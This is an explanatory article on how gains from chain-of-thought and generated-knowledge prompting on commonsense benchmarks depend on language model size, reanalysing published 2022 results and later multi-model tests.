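# Reasoning prompts and model size on commonsense benchmarks

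## The benchmarks, the prompts and how a gain is measured

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a language model to write out intermediate steps before it answers a question. A related technique, generated knowledge, puts short statements written by a language model before the question. Both can raise accuracy, and chain-of-thought prompting often raises it a lot in mathematics. The gains are smaller and less consistent on commonsense questions, which people answer from everyday experience, and researchers disagree about how these gains depend on model size.

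Size here means the number of parameters, the values inside a model that are set by training. As size increases from a few hundred million parameters to tens of billions, the accuracy gained from the added text could grow, shrink or vanish. It might grow because larger models write better steps. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, reported that their smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and that gains appeared only near 100 billion parameters. It might shrink because larger models already have the information the added text would supply. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning*, raised that possibility for outside knowledge in general, though their own method still helped models of 11 billion parameters. Or there may be almost nothing left to gain. Sprague,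 Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, ran 14 models on 20 datasets and found that step-by-step reasoning had large benefits in mathematics and formal logic but little or none on commonsense questions.

These findings need not contradict each other, since they come from different models, prompts and questions, but the general claims people draw from them conflict. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, note that in early work chain-of-thought prompting helped large models and hurt small ones, while in later work the models that gained most were those that do not reason unprompted, which are often older or smaller. The cleanest evidence comes from a size series, a set of models from one family and generation that a developer releases at several parameter counts. Google's LaMDA, for example, came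 in five sizes from 422 million to 137 billion parameters. A comparison across families mixes the effect of size with the effects of everything else that differs between developers.

### One question, three prompts

A prompt is the text that a model receives. A few-shot prompt puts examples before the real question, while a zero-shot prompt contains only the question and sometimes an instruction. In few-shot prompts for a direct answer, each example gives only a question and its answer. In chain-of-thought prompting, the examples also show the reasoning steps between the question and the answer, and the model responds in the same form. Zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting replaces the examples with an instruction such as "think step by step".

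One question from the CommonsenseQA benchmark appears in two of these papers: "Aside from water and nourishment what does your dog need?" The options are "bone", "charm", "petted", "lots of attention" and "walked", and the answer key gives "lots of attention".

Answering directly, the model that Liu and colleagues used chose "walked". It gave that option a probability of 0.55 and the correct one 0.04. (Anyone who has owned a dog may feel some sympathy.)

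The 137-billion-parameter LaMDA also got the question wrong when it wrote out steps. In the output printed by Wei and colleagues, it first wrote that the answer must be something a dog needs, then that "only bone is something that a dog needs", and chose the bone. These steps have the right form, because they copy the worked examples almost word for word, but they only restate the question and then assert an answer without support. A benchmark score does not distinguish written steps like these from real inference.

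When Liu and colleagues supplied the fact "Dogs need attention and affection" before the question, the same model that had chosen "walked" gave the correct option a score of 0.91. LaMDA was not tested with that statement, so the example illustrates the three forms but doesn't show which works best.

In generated knowledge prompting, a generator writes statements and a reader uses them to choose an answer. In Liu and colleagues' main experiments, the generator was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which usually wrote 20 statements per question. The reader scored every option with the question alone and again with each statement placed before the question. The final answer was the option with the highest single score. The researchers wrote five demonstrations per task to show GPT-3 what to write, taking care that the statements did not give away the answer. For a question about how many wings penguins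 have, a good statement was "Birds have two wings. Penguin is a kind of bird", not "Penguins have two wings".

In ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, the same model writes the reasoning text and uses it to answer. A larger model may then gain more because it writes better text or because it uses the text better, and accuracy figures alone cannot distinguish the two.

### The benchmarks

Most of the commonsense evidence comes from eight tests. The chance level is the accuracy that random guessing would reach. The last two tests come from BIG-bench, a large collaborative collection of tasks for language models.

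| Benchmark | Task | Options | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Answer a short question about everyday things | 5 | 20% |
| Social IQa | Infer a motive, feeling or next action in a social scene | 3 | 33.3% |
| PIQA | Pick the better way to reach a practical goal | 2 | 50% |
| WinoGrande | Decide which of two things a sentence refers to | 2 | 50% |
| HellaSwag | Pick the most plausible continuation of a scene | 4 | 25% |
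| StrategyQA | Answer a yes/no question with unstated steps | 2 | 50% |
| BIG-bench sports | Judge whether a sentence about sport is plausible | 2 | 50% |
| BIG-bench dates | Work out a date and write it down | Free text | Near 0% |

The commonsense benchmarks test quite different things. A typical item in *PIQA* (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2019) gives two ways to make an outdoor pillow: blow into a tin can and tie it with a rubber band, or do the same with a trash bag. In about 60% of the items, the two solutions differ by only a word or two. In one item from Social IQa, introduced in *SocialIQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019), Alex spills food all over the floor, and the question is whether Alex will want to taste the food, mop up, or run around in the mess. WinoGrande uses pairs of nearly identical sentences in which one trigger word changes the answer. *GPT-Neo for commonsense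 reasoning* (2022) gives the example of a trophy that does not fit into a suitcase because it is too large. Here "it" refers to the trophy, but if "large" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase.

CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA matter most for reasoning prompts because they are near opposite ends of the range in how much reasoning their questions need. *CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) started from ConceptNet, a database of everyday relations between concepts. Crowd workers saw a concept such as "river" with three related places and wrote questions that each fit only one of the three. They then added two more wrong options. One question asks where on a river you can hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day, and a person sees right away that the answer is a waterfall. Such questions leave little to work out, but calling them one-step recall is a simplification.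 In a sample of 100 questions, the researchers counted an average of 1.75 skills per question, such as knowing where things are or what causes what.

Much of the difficulty of CommonsenseQA comes from having to distinguish between similar answer options. BERT-large, a 2018 model trained on the benchmark, scored 55.9%, while people scored 88.9%. When random wrong options replaced the carefully chosen ones, the model scored 92.3%. So if written steps help on CommonsenseQA, they probably help the model compare options rather than carry out a long inference.

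*Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (Geva, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) introduced StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions written so that the wording does not reveal the steps needed to answer them. Answering "Can a microwave melt a Toyota Prius battery?" requires knowing the type of battery, the material inside it, that material's melting point, and the temperature a microwave can reach. The questions average 2.9 steps, and two experts who checked a sample of 100 judged 95.5% of them to be multi-step. Writing out the steps could plausibly help, since each intermediate fact is then available for the next step. It could also hurt, because one wrong fact early on can make the later steps wrong.

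The BIG-bench tasks fit the "commonsense" label even less well. In the sports task, a model must judge whether a sentence such as "Joao Moutinho caught the screen pass in the NFC championship" is plausible, which requires knowing that he plays soccer and that the championship is American football, then comparing the two. The date task is close to arithmetic. Sprague and colleagues call a problem symbolic if it has a natural and widely agreed formal system, and they give the CommonsenseQA river question as an example that lacks one. Calendar sums seem to meet their definition, so an average over "commonsense" benchmarks that includes the date task can show a gain that comes mostly from date arithmetic.

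Scores just above chance are also hard to interpret. On StrategyQA, a program that always gives the more common answer scores 53.9% on the test set. On Social IQa, Sap and colleagues trained BERT-large on the answer options alone, without the scene or question, and it scored 45.5%, where guessing gives 33.3%. A small model that beats chance by a few points may have learned only patterns in how people wrote the options.

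### Two ways of scoring

The probabilities in the dog example come from likelihood scoring. The researcher never asks the model to write an answer. Instead the program computes how probable the model finds each option as a continuation of the question, and takes the highest. If option *a* consists of tokens (word pieces) *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, its score after question *q* is

*s*(*a*) = log *p*(*a*₁ | *q*) + log *p*(*a*₂ | *q*, *a*₁) + …

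Liu and colleagues then turned the scores into probabilities by dividing exp *s*(*a*) by its sum over all the options. Each additional token adds a zero or negative term to *s*(*a*), so this scoring tends to work against long options. Likelihood scoring always yields a choice, however weak the model. Talmor and colleagues tried an early version on CommonsenseQA with a language model that had not been trained on the task. They joined each option to the question and chose the most probable string. The model scored about 25%, slightly above the 20% expected from guessing.

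Alternatively, the model can write freely and a program can extract the answer from the text, for instance by looking for a letter after "the answer is". Chain-of-thought prompting needs generated text anyway, so most studies of it score this way. The program may find no answer in the text, and scorers usually count that response as wrong. Wei and colleagues noticed that small models often repeated themselves or never reached a conclusion.

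Unreadable answers can affect a score more than anything else does. The smallest GPT-3 model tested, at roughly 350 million parameters, scored 20.6% on StrategyQA with direct answers and 0.9% with chain-of-thought prompting. Random guessing would score about 50%, because the questions are yes/no. A score of 0.9% almost certainly means that the model hardly ever produced a readable yes or no, and the apparent loss of nearly 20 points is very weak evidence about its reasoning.

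Researchers can limit how much answer formatting distorts scores. Sprague and colleagues adapted their answer-reading program to each model and dataset to keep the share of unparseable answers low. Ariel and colleagues, working mostly on mathematics and logic, scored their data under both a strict rule that required the requested format and a looser rule that also accepted correct answers in the wrong format. Human raters confirmed that 98.1% of the answers accepted only by the looser rule were correct.

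Mixing likelihood and free-text scoring within one comparison is worse than using either throughout. A model that guesses blindly on five-option questions gets about 20% under likelihood scoring, but 15% under free-text scoring if a quarter of its written answers can't be parsed. If its direct answers are scored by likelihood and its chain-of-thought answers as free text, reasoning seems to lower its accuracy by 5 points when it has had no effect. Small models produce more unparseable answers, so this error would affect them most.

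### Fixes and breaks

The gain is a model's accuracy with the added reasoning minus its accuracy when answering directly, in percentage points, on the same questions. A rise from 60% to 66% is a gain of 6 points. A model may reason in writing even when the prompt requests only the answer, so Ariel and colleagues distinguish a requested baseline, which relies on the prompt alone, from a forced one, in which the researcher starts the answer for the model and stops the model a few words later.

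A gain is also a net figure. Added reasoning corrects some wrong answers and spoils some right ones. Let *D* be the direct accuracy, written as a fraction. Let *f*, the fix rate, be the share of wrong direct answers that the reasoning makes right, and let *b*, the break rate, be the share of right direct answers that it makes wrong. Of all questions, *D* × (1 − *b*) were right and stay right, and (1 − *D*) × *f* were wrong and become right. Those two groups make up the new accuracy. Subtracting *D* leaves the gain:

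*G* = (1 − *D*) × *f* − *D* × *b*

Two invented cases show why this is worth the trouble.

| Invented case | *D* | *f* | *b* | Fixed, per 10,000 questions | Broken, per 10,000 questions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 1,125 | 1,000 | 1.25 points |
| Large model | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 450 | 340 | 1.1 points |

The gains in the last column are nearly equal, even though the two models differ greatly in how often reasoning fixes or spoils an answer. Both gains are small enough that sampling error, the luck of which questions a test contains, could produce or hide either. The small model's reasoning spoils two in five of the answers that were right, and the model comes out ahead only because it has so many wrong answers to fix. The large model's reasoning fixes wrong answers at twice that model's rate and spoils right ones at a tenth of its rate, but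 it has few wrong answers to fix.

Under this formula, a gain can never exceed 1 − *D*, so a model that is right 85% of the time can gain at most 15 points. Reasoning helps only if the ratio of the fix rate to the break rate, *f*/*b*, is greater than *D*/(1 − *D*). That ratio must be more than a third at a direct accuracy of 25%, and more than about 5.7 at 85%. If the fix and break rates stayed constant, the gain would therefore shrink as direct accuracy rose and eventually become a loss.

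A high fix rate alone is weak evidence of a gain. If a model guesses at random among five options, then guesses again after writing irrelevant text, it will on average fix 20% of its wrong answers and break 80% of its right ones, so its accuracy will not change.

Fixes and breaks can also come from different kinds of text. Liu and colleagues had experts label generated statements that had changed whether an answer was right, on one benchmark about numbers and another about school science. The experts did not know which way each answer had changed. They judged 93% of the statements behind fixes to be helpful. They judged 39% of the statements behind breaks to be harmful, but 21% to be helpful, so a model can answer incorrectly even when given a helpful statement.

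Two accuracy figures are not enough to work out what share of wrong answers the reasoning fixed and what share of right answers it broke. Wei and colleagues report that the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM, another Google model, went from 65.4% to 68.1% on CommonsenseQA. Reasoning could have produced that 2.7-point gain by fixing about 8% of the wrong answers and breaking none of the right ones, or by fixing 30% and breaking about 12%. Telling these cases apart requires the model's answers to each question with and without reasoning.

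## The 2022 studies of model families at several sizes

The belief that written reasoning helps only very large models comes from a few 2022 papers, mostly one by Wei and colleagues. They ran the same prompts on several sizes of the same model and reported that gains in mathematics began near 100 billion parameters. In the caption of their commonsense table, they make the same claim about model size without giving a number, but the scores in the table fit it rather badly.

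Surveys soon turned the finding into a rule. *Reasoning with Language Model Prompting* (2022) states that chain-of-thought prompting brings no gain below 100 billion parameters and may do harm. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) concludes that large models may be a better choice for general reasoning than small models trained for specific tasks. It cites Wei and colleagues, and a 2022 study by Suzgun and colleagues of BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-bench tasks. Yu, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought Prompting Strategies*, cite the same two papers for a threshold of roughly 10 billion parameters. Because the same evidence has led to thresholds a factor of ten apart, the original scores are worth rechecking.

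Newer models have replaced all the models in these studies. The older models' scores still matter because the belief originated with them, and because few other experiments ran the same set of prompts on three model families at several sizes.

### How Wei and colleagues compared sizes

The three series were LaMDA (five sizes up to 137 billion parameters), GPT-3 (four models, presumably from 350 million to 175 billion) and PaLM (8, 62 and 540 billion). Wei and colleagues also tested UL2, an open Google model with 20 billion parameters, and Codex, an OpenAI model for code whose size they did not list.

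For CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA, the researchers made the worked examples by picking random questions from the training data and writing the reasoning steps by hand. The two BIG-bench tasks have no training data, so the researchers used the first ten questions as examples and the rest as the test. The models used greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next token every time, so each question got one chain of reasoning and one answer. LaMDA's scores are averages over five random orders of the examples, and the other models' scores come from one order.

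The main strength of this design is that the prompt stays fixed within a model family while the model changes. Its main weakness is that all the results depend on a few hand-written examples. On the sports task, LaMDA 137B scored 59.5% when prompted to answer without reasoning steps. It scored 85.8% with steps written by one author, and 75.4% and 81.1% with steps written by two others, so the gain ranged from about 16 to 26 points.

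### The commonsense scores

Each cell gives the direct score, the score with chain-of-thought prompting and, in brackets, the gain in percentage points. Chance is 20% on CommonsenseQA, 50% on StrategyQA and sports, and near zero on dates.

| Model | CommonsenseQA | StrategyQA | Sports | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA 422M | 20.1 → 19.2 (−0.9) | 46.4 → 24.9 (−21.5) | 50.0 → 49.7 (−0.3) | 1.9 → 1.6 (−0.3) |
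| LaMDA 2B | 20.2 → 19.6 (−0.6) | 52.6 → 45.2 (−7.4) | 49.3 → 57.5 (+8.2) | 8.0 → 6.8 (−1.2) |
| LaMDA 8B | 19.0 → 20.3 (+1.3) | 54.1 → 46.8 (−7.3) | 50.0 → 52.1 (+2.1) | 9.5 → 5.4 (−4.1) |
| LaMDA 68B | 37.0 → 44.1 (+7.1) | 59.6 → 62.2 (+2.6) | 55.2 → 77.5 (+22.3) | 15.5 → 18.6 (+3.1) |
| LaMDA 137B | 53.6 → 57.9 (+4.3) | 62.4 → 65.4 (+3.0) | 59.5 → 85.8 (+26.3) | 21.5 → 26.8 (+5.3) |
| GPT-3 350M (presumed) | 14.7 → 15.2 (+0.5) | 20.6 → 0.9 (−19.7) | 33.8 → 41.6 (+7.8) | 4.3 → 0.9 (−3.4) |
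| GPT-3 1.3B (presumed) | 12.0 → 19.2 (+7.2) | 45.8 → 35.7 (−10.1) | 0.0 → 26.9 (+26.9) | 4.0 → 1.4 (−2.6) |
| GPT-3 6.7B (presumed) | 19.0 → 24.0 (+5.0) | 53.6 → 50.0 (−3.6) | 0.0 → 4.4 (+4.4) | 8.9 → 4.9 (−4.0) |
| GPT-3 175B (presumed) | 79.5 → 73.5 (−6.0) | 65.9 → 65.4 (−0.5) | 69.6 → 82.4 (+12.8) | 43.8 → 52.1 (+8.3) |
| PaLM 8B | 19.8 → 24.9 (+5.1) | 55.6 → 53.5 (−2.1) | 55.1 → 75.2 (+20.1) | 12.9 → 13.1 (+0.2) |
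| PaLM 62B | 65.4 → 68.1 (+2.7) | 58.4 → 63.4 (+5.0) | 72.1 → 93.6 (+21.5) | 29.8 → 44.7 (+14.9) |
| PaLM 540B | 78.1 → 79.9 (+1.8) | 68.6 → 77.8 (+9.2) | 80.5 → 95.4 (+14.9) | 49.0 → 65.3 (+16.3) |
| UL2 20B | 34.2 → 51.4 (+17.2) | 59.0 → 53.3 (−5.7) | 57.9 → 65.3 (+7.4) | 13.5 → 14.0 (+0.5) |
| Codex | 82.3 → 77.9 (−4.4) | 67.1 → 73.2 (+6.1) | 71.7 → 98.5 (+26.8) | 49.0 → 64.8 (+15.8) |

Wei and colleagues also tested SayCan, in which a model turns a request into a list of robot actions. Reasoning prompts raised PaLM's scores by 5.8, 4.2 and 10.9 points, in order from the smallest model to the largest. The test has only 120 requests, so each counts for 0.8 points and differences of a few points mean little.

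In PaLM, the effect of model size on the gain from reasoning prompts varies by benchmark. As the model grows, the gain on CommonsenseQA falls from 5.1 points to 2.7 and then 1.8, while the result on StrategyQA goes from a loss of 2.1 points to gains of 5.0 and 9.2. On sports questions, the smallest PaLM gains 20.1 points, more than the largest. Date questions follow the same pattern as mathematics, with no gain at 8 billion parameters and about 15 points from 62 billion on.

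The rise on StrategyQA is firmer than the fall on CommonsenseQA. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) lists 2,290 questions for StrategyQA and 1,221 for CommonsenseQA. With 1,221 questions, sampling error alone puts a margin of 3 to 4 points around each of PaLM's gains on CommonsenseQA. This is a 95% range that treats the two scores behind each gain as independent, so it is probably a little too wide. The 3.3-point fall in the gain between the smallest and largest models could easily be luck, but the 11.3-point rise on StrategyQA could not. The exact size of that rise is in some doubt, because Wei and colleagues give the largest model's score as 77.8% in their table and 75.6% in their main text. The lower score would cut that model's gain from 9.2 points to 7.0.

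Part of the pattern comes from how much room each model had to improve. Dividing the gain by the share of direct answers that were wrong gives the net share of errors that reasoning removed. The table below shows this share for PaLM and also includes GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems.

| Benchmark | PaLM 8B: gain (errors removed) | PaLM 62B: gain (errors removed) | PaLM 540B: gain (errors removed) |
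|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | +5.1 (6%) | +2.7 (8%) | +1.8 (8%) |
| StrategyQA | −2.1 (−5%) | +5.0 (12%) | +9.2 (29%) |
| Sports | +20.1 (45%) | +21.5 (77%) | +14.9 (76%) |
| Dates | +0.2 (0%) | +14.9 (21%) | +16.3 (32%) |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | −0.8 (−1%) | +20.3 (22%) | +39.0 (48%) |

On CommonsenseQA, the reasoning steps removed a small and nearly constant share of the errors at every model size. The gain in points shrank because the larger models got far more questions right without the steps, leaving fewer errors to remove. On sports, too, the gain fell from 21.5 to 14.9 points but did not fall as a share of the errors.

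Wei and colleagues expect chain-of-thought prompting to help most when the task is hard and needs several steps, the model is large, and direct accuracy rises only slowly with size. This intuition fits the PaLM results, where direct accuracy rose by 58 points on CommonsenseQA between the smallest and largest model, but by only 13 on StrategyQA.

### Testing the size claim

Of the ten models in the table with fewer than 100 billion parameters, nine gain from chain of thought on sports, eight on CommonsenseQA, four on dates and two on StrategyQA. None would gain if the benefit began near 100 billion. Wei and colleagues also make a weaker claim in an appendix, that chain of thought hurts most models under 10 billion parameters. This is true for StrategyQA, where all seven such models lose accuracy, and for dates, where six do. It is not true for CommonsenseQA, where two lose accuracy, or for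 sports, where one does, and each of these losses is less than a point.

A raw count of gains overstates the benefit to small models, though, because many of their gains are meaningless. The most extreme example is GPT-3 1.3B's 26.9-point gain on sports, the largest in the table. The model's direct score was 0.0%, far below chance, almost certainly because its answers couldn't be parsed. The gain therefore probably measures how often the worked examples got the model to write a yes or a no.

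Unreadable answers also produce false losses, such as GPT-3 350M's drop to 0.9% on StrategyQA. LaMDA 422M has a smaller drop, from 46.4% to 24.9%, which is about what a model would score by guessing blindly if half its answers were unreadable. The next two LaMDA models also score below 50% with reasoning. Some of these models may have reasoned to wrong answers, but that can't be distinguished from a failure to finish by the scores alone.

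On CommonsenseQA, the three smallest LaMDA models score between 19.0% and 20.3% with either prompt, about what guessing would give. Because these models can't do the task at all, their scores can't show whether reasoning helps them.

Of the small models' gains, PaLM 8B's are the hardest to dismiss. Its 75.2% on sports is far above chance, and even its 24.9% on CommonsenseQA is unlikely to be luck on 1,221 questions. Sports may be a favourable case because the worked examples contain a ready-made method, but an 8-billion-parameter model was still able to use it. LaMDA 8B, with the same number of parameters and the same examples, gained only 2.1 points, so something other than size must explain most of the difference.

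CommonsenseQA shows no threshold near 100 billion parameters once scores that look like guessing are excluded. Every model that scores clearly above chance with either prompt does better with the reasoning prompt, except GPT-3 175B and Codex, which had the highest direct-prompt scores on the benchmark, 79.5% and 82.3%.

UL2, with 20 billion parameters, has the largest gain on CommonsenseQA, 17.2 points, but it loses 5.7 points on StrategyQA. Its direct score of 34.2% on CommonsenseQA looks low for a model that can reach 51.4%, so the direct prompt may have suited it badly, and the worked steps may have made up for that. UL2 has a different design from the other models and belongs to none of the three series, so it is weak evidence for any trend with size. Its gain is still decent evidence that reasoning prompts can help models with fewer than 100 billion parameters.

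The StrategyQA results support the claim about model size better. Reasoning prompts lower accuracy for models under 10 billion parameters and raise it for the largest LaMDA and PaLM models. But they also raise accuracy by 2.6 points for the smaller LaMDA 68B and 5.0 points for PaLM 62B, while GPT-3 175B doesn't improve.

### Why the GPT-3 models are a poor size series

OpenAI did not publish sizes for the GPT-3 models that Wei and colleagues used. The researchers matched each model's name to a known list of sizes and qualified the matches with "presumably". Kojima and colleagues made a similar inference from the names.

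The models also differ in training data and in instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. Kojima and colleagues note that the largest model, text-davinci-002, was trained on data collected up to June 2021, and the three smaller ones on data up to October 2019. Direct accuracy on CommonsenseQA rises from 19.0% at 6.7 billion parameters to 79.5% at 175 billion, but these differences make it impossible to tell how much of the rise is due to size.

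Tuning can make a large difference to how much a reasoning prompt helps. Kojima and colleagues tested an instruction to think step by step on three versions of the largest GPT-3, all presumably with 175 billion parameters. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, the original model gained 15.7 points, text-davinci-001 gained 39.8 and text-davinci-002 gained 61.0.

Models of the same listed size can also score very differently on commonsense questions. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) tested two versions of Codex, listing both at 175 billion parameters. With chain-of-thought prompting, the older version scored 46.6% on CommonsenseQA and the newer one 79.0%. By comparison, doubling the size of LaMDA from 68 to 137 billion parameters raised its score by 13.8 points.

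Size is also confounded with the amount of training. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists the training computation for some of these models. PaLM 62B received more than twice as much as LaMDA 68B, despite having slightly fewer parameters. This probably partly explains why it answered 65.4% of CommonsenseQA correctly without reasoning, against 37.0% for LaMDA.

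### Where the figure of 100 billion came from

Model size has a much clearer effect in mathematics. As PaLM grew, its gain on GSM8K rose from −0.8 points to 20.3 and then 39.0. The small LaMDA and GPT-3 models all lost accuracy, while the largest gained 7.8 and 31.3 points respectively. No commonsense benchmark shows growth on that scale, partly because direct answers leave more room for improvement in mathematics. Even PaLM 540B got only 17.9% of GSM8K right without written steps.

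A threshold of 100 billion parameters is too high even for mathematics. Reasoning prompts raised the score of the 62-billion-parameter PaLM from 9.6% to 29.9% on GSM8K and from 7.3% to 73.7% on MultiArith. They also raised UL2's scores on all five mathematics benchmarks, though by no more than about 3 points.

The reported model size at which gains appear is a rough estimate because the tested sizes were far apart. PaLM had no model between 8 and 62 billion parameters, LaMDA had none between 8 and 68 billion, and GPT-3 had none between 6.7 and 175 billion. If gains begin within one of these gaps, the results can't show the exact size.

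Wei, Tay and colleagues made the claim part of a broader theory. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and they extend the term to a prompting technique that brings no benefit until a model is large enough. Their text gives about 100 billion parameters for chain-of-thought prompting. Their own table of thresholds, however, lists 68 billion for mathematics problems (LaMDA) and 62 billion for StrategyQA (PaLM), so the round number seems to be a generous rounding up. They also warn that such a threshold is not a fixed property of an ability, and that better training data could lower it. (Whether the jumps are partly a product of how accuracy is scored is a separate dispute.)

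Results on BIG-Bench Hard give stronger support for a high size threshold. *UL2* (2022) compares direct and chain-of-thought scores for instruction-tuned Flan models. Chain-of-thought prompting lowered the average score by 3.9 points at 11 billion parameters, 3.2 at 20 billion and 2.6 at 62 billion, then raised it by 8.4 points at 540 billion. The models come from three families, but the two largest are both PaLM models, and the effect of chain-of-thought prompting rose by 11 points between them.

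BIG-Bench Hard is a mixture of tasks, so its average can't show how reasoning prompts affect performance on commonsense questions. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, reasoning prompts still lowered the 540-billion-parameter model's score by 2.6 points. Yu and colleagues, citing Suzgun and colleagues, write that the benefit of chain-of-thought prompting depends heavily on the quality of the model's own knowledge when a question doesn't contain the facts needed to answer it. This would apply to most commonsense questions.

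### The errors that a larger PaLM fixed

To find out why larger models gained more, Wei and colleagues read 45 wrong answers by PaLM 62B and sorted them by the type of error in the reasoning. The model had misunderstood the question in 20 cases and left out a step in 18. The other 7 had various faults, including invented facts and repetition. PaLM 540B solved a substantial share of the problems in each group, and the researchers took this as consistent with models acquiring a range of language and logic skills as they grow.

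The printed examples are all mathematics problems. One asks how many pieces Tracy gets when she cuts a 4-foot wire into 6-inch pieces. PaLM 62B multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24. PaLM 540B converted the wire's length to 48 inches, divided by 6 and answered 8.

The check included only problems that PaLM 62B got wrong, so it could find problems that only PaLM 540B solved but not ones that only PaLM 540B failed. It therefore can't show whether the larger model makes fewer mistakes of this kind overall. It also didn't compare reasoning with direct answers, so it can't show how many of the 45 problems PaLM 540B would have solved without reasoning steps.

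The explanation also fits commonsense questions poorly. A missing step is a plausible cause of failure on StrategyQA's multi-step questions, but a less plausible one on CommonsenseQA. Wei and colleagues also attribute small models' failures to weak arithmetic, which would not explain errors on a commonsense question such as what a dog needs. They note that a model can more easily reach the right answer through wrong reasoning when it only has to pick an option or answer yes or no.

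*Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022) reports that training much smaller models on written reasoning brought out some of the same abilities. The paper acknowledges that this does not disprove the claim about prompting, and suggests that the training worked because the domains were narrow. Results might differ on tasks that need broad knowledge.

### Results from single models

Two other papers from 2022 often appear as evidence about size, but most of their commonsense results come from one model at a time.

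Kojima and colleagues introduced the zero-shot form of chain-of-thought prompting, which uses the instruction "Let's think step by step". The model wrote its reasoning, then gave its final answer in response to a second prompt containing that reasoning. They report commonsense scores only for text-davinci-002. Its CommonsenseQA score fell from 68.8% to 64.6% with this method. The same model lost 6.0 points with Wei and colleagues' worked examples, so the loss does not seem to depend on one particular prompt.

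One of their examples asks where a well-used toy car is likely to be, and the answer key lists "child's room". The model got it right when it answered directly. With reasoning, it wrote that the car would be in a child's room, that a child's room is in a house, and that the answer was therefore "house". Each step is reasonable, but the extra one led the model to replace the best option with a vaguer one.

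Sometimes the model gave more than one option. When asked what is necessary for getting in shape, it answered "B, C, and D". The scoring rule took the first capital letter, B, which happened to be correct.

On StrategyQA, the gain from reasoning depended on the wording of the prompt for direct answers. When that prompt ended with "The answer (Yes or No) is", direct answers scored 12.7%, far too low for a yes/no test, and reasoning scored 54.8%, a gain of 42.1 points. When Kojima and colleagues shortened the ending to "The answer is", direct answers scored 54.3% and reasoning with the matching short prompt scored 52.3%, a loss of 2.0 points.

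Kojima and colleagues tested the effect of size only on mathematics, using models from 0.3 to 540 billion parameters. On GSM8K, the reasoning prompt raised PaLM's score by 0.3 points at 8 billion parameters, 3.5 at 62 billion and 30.5 at 540 billion. These results don't show how size affects the gain on commonsense questions.

Wang and colleagues' method, self-consistency, samples many chains of reasoning for the same question and takes the most common final answer. They sampled 40 chains per question and averaged the results over ten runs. In one example, PaLM 540B generated a greedy chain that included the false claim that Albany, Georgia is the most populous Albany in the United States. Two sampled chains included Albany, New York instead, which led to the right answer.

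Wang and colleagues report their improvement over a single reasoning chain. Calculating the gain over direct answers also requires the direct-answer scores from Wei and colleagues, who used the same worked examples.

| Model and benchmark | Direct | One chain | Vote over 40 chains | Vote minus direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2 20B, CommonsenseQA | 34.2 | 51.4 | 55.7 | +21.5 |
| LaMDA 137B, CommonsenseQA | 53.6 | 57.9 | 63.1 | +9.5 |
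| PaLM 540B, CommonsenseQA | 78.1 | 79.0 | 80.7 | +2.6 |
| UL2 20B, StrategyQA | 59.0 | 53.3 | 54.9 | −4.1 |
| LaMDA 137B, StrategyQA | 62.4 | 65.4 | 67.8 | +5.4 |
| PaLM 540B, StrategyQA | 68.6 | 75.3 | 81.6 | +13.0 |

(The single-chain scores for PaLM differ slightly from those in Wei and colleagues' table.)

Voting helped in all six cases, but the benchmarks still differed. The gain over direct answering was smallest for the largest model on CommonsenseQA and largest for that same model on StrategyQA. The three models come from different families, so this contrast could reflect their training as much as their size. The comparison also slightly favours reasoning, because it sets a vote over 40 chains against a single direct answer.

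Wang and colleagues compared different sizes of the same model only on GSM8K, using LaMDA. Voting helped at every size, but it helped the smaller models less. They attributed this to abilities such as arithmetic appearing only in larger models.

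## Tests of many instruction-tuned models since 2024

Small models now do far better on commonsense questions than they did in 2022. The 8-billion-parameter LaMDA scored 19.0% on CommonsenseQA with a few-shot prompt for direct answers, about the same as guessing. Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released in 2024, scores 76.5% with the same kind of prompt. Most models with 7 or 8 billion parameters are now accurate enough for their scores to show whether reasoning helps.

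Most models of 1 to 10 billion parameters now come in an instruction-tuned version. Sprague and colleagues note that this tuning includes a lot of chain of thought, and that Llama 3.1 writes out steps by default when given a reasoning problem. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says the model size needed for chain-of-thought prompting to work is falling, partly because developers fine-tune models for it. The same tuning makes gains from reasoning prompts harder to measure. Ariel and colleagues found that the choice between a requested and a forced baseline can change which of two models gains more.

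### Little average gain

Sprague and colleagues first reviewed published results. They searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences, found 516 that mentioned chain of thought at least twice, and kept the 110 that compared it with direct answers. These papers contained 1,218 comparisons on 264 datasets. When a paper had tried several prompts, the researchers used the best chain-of-thought score and the best direct-answer score, which made a badly worded direct prompt less likely to exaggerate the benefit of chain of thought.

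Reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. In the other eleven categories, including commonsense, average accuracy was 56.1% without reasoning and 56.8% with it. The meta-analysis doesn't sort its results by model size, so it doesn't show whether models of some sizes had large gains despite a small average gain.

The researchers ran their own experiments on 20 datasets and 14 models. They classed five of the datasets as commonsense: CommonsenseQA, StrategyQA, Social IQa, PIQA and WinoGrande. The open-weight models had between 7 and 72 billion parameters, and the rest were commercial models of unpublished size. The main experiment used zero-shot prompts.

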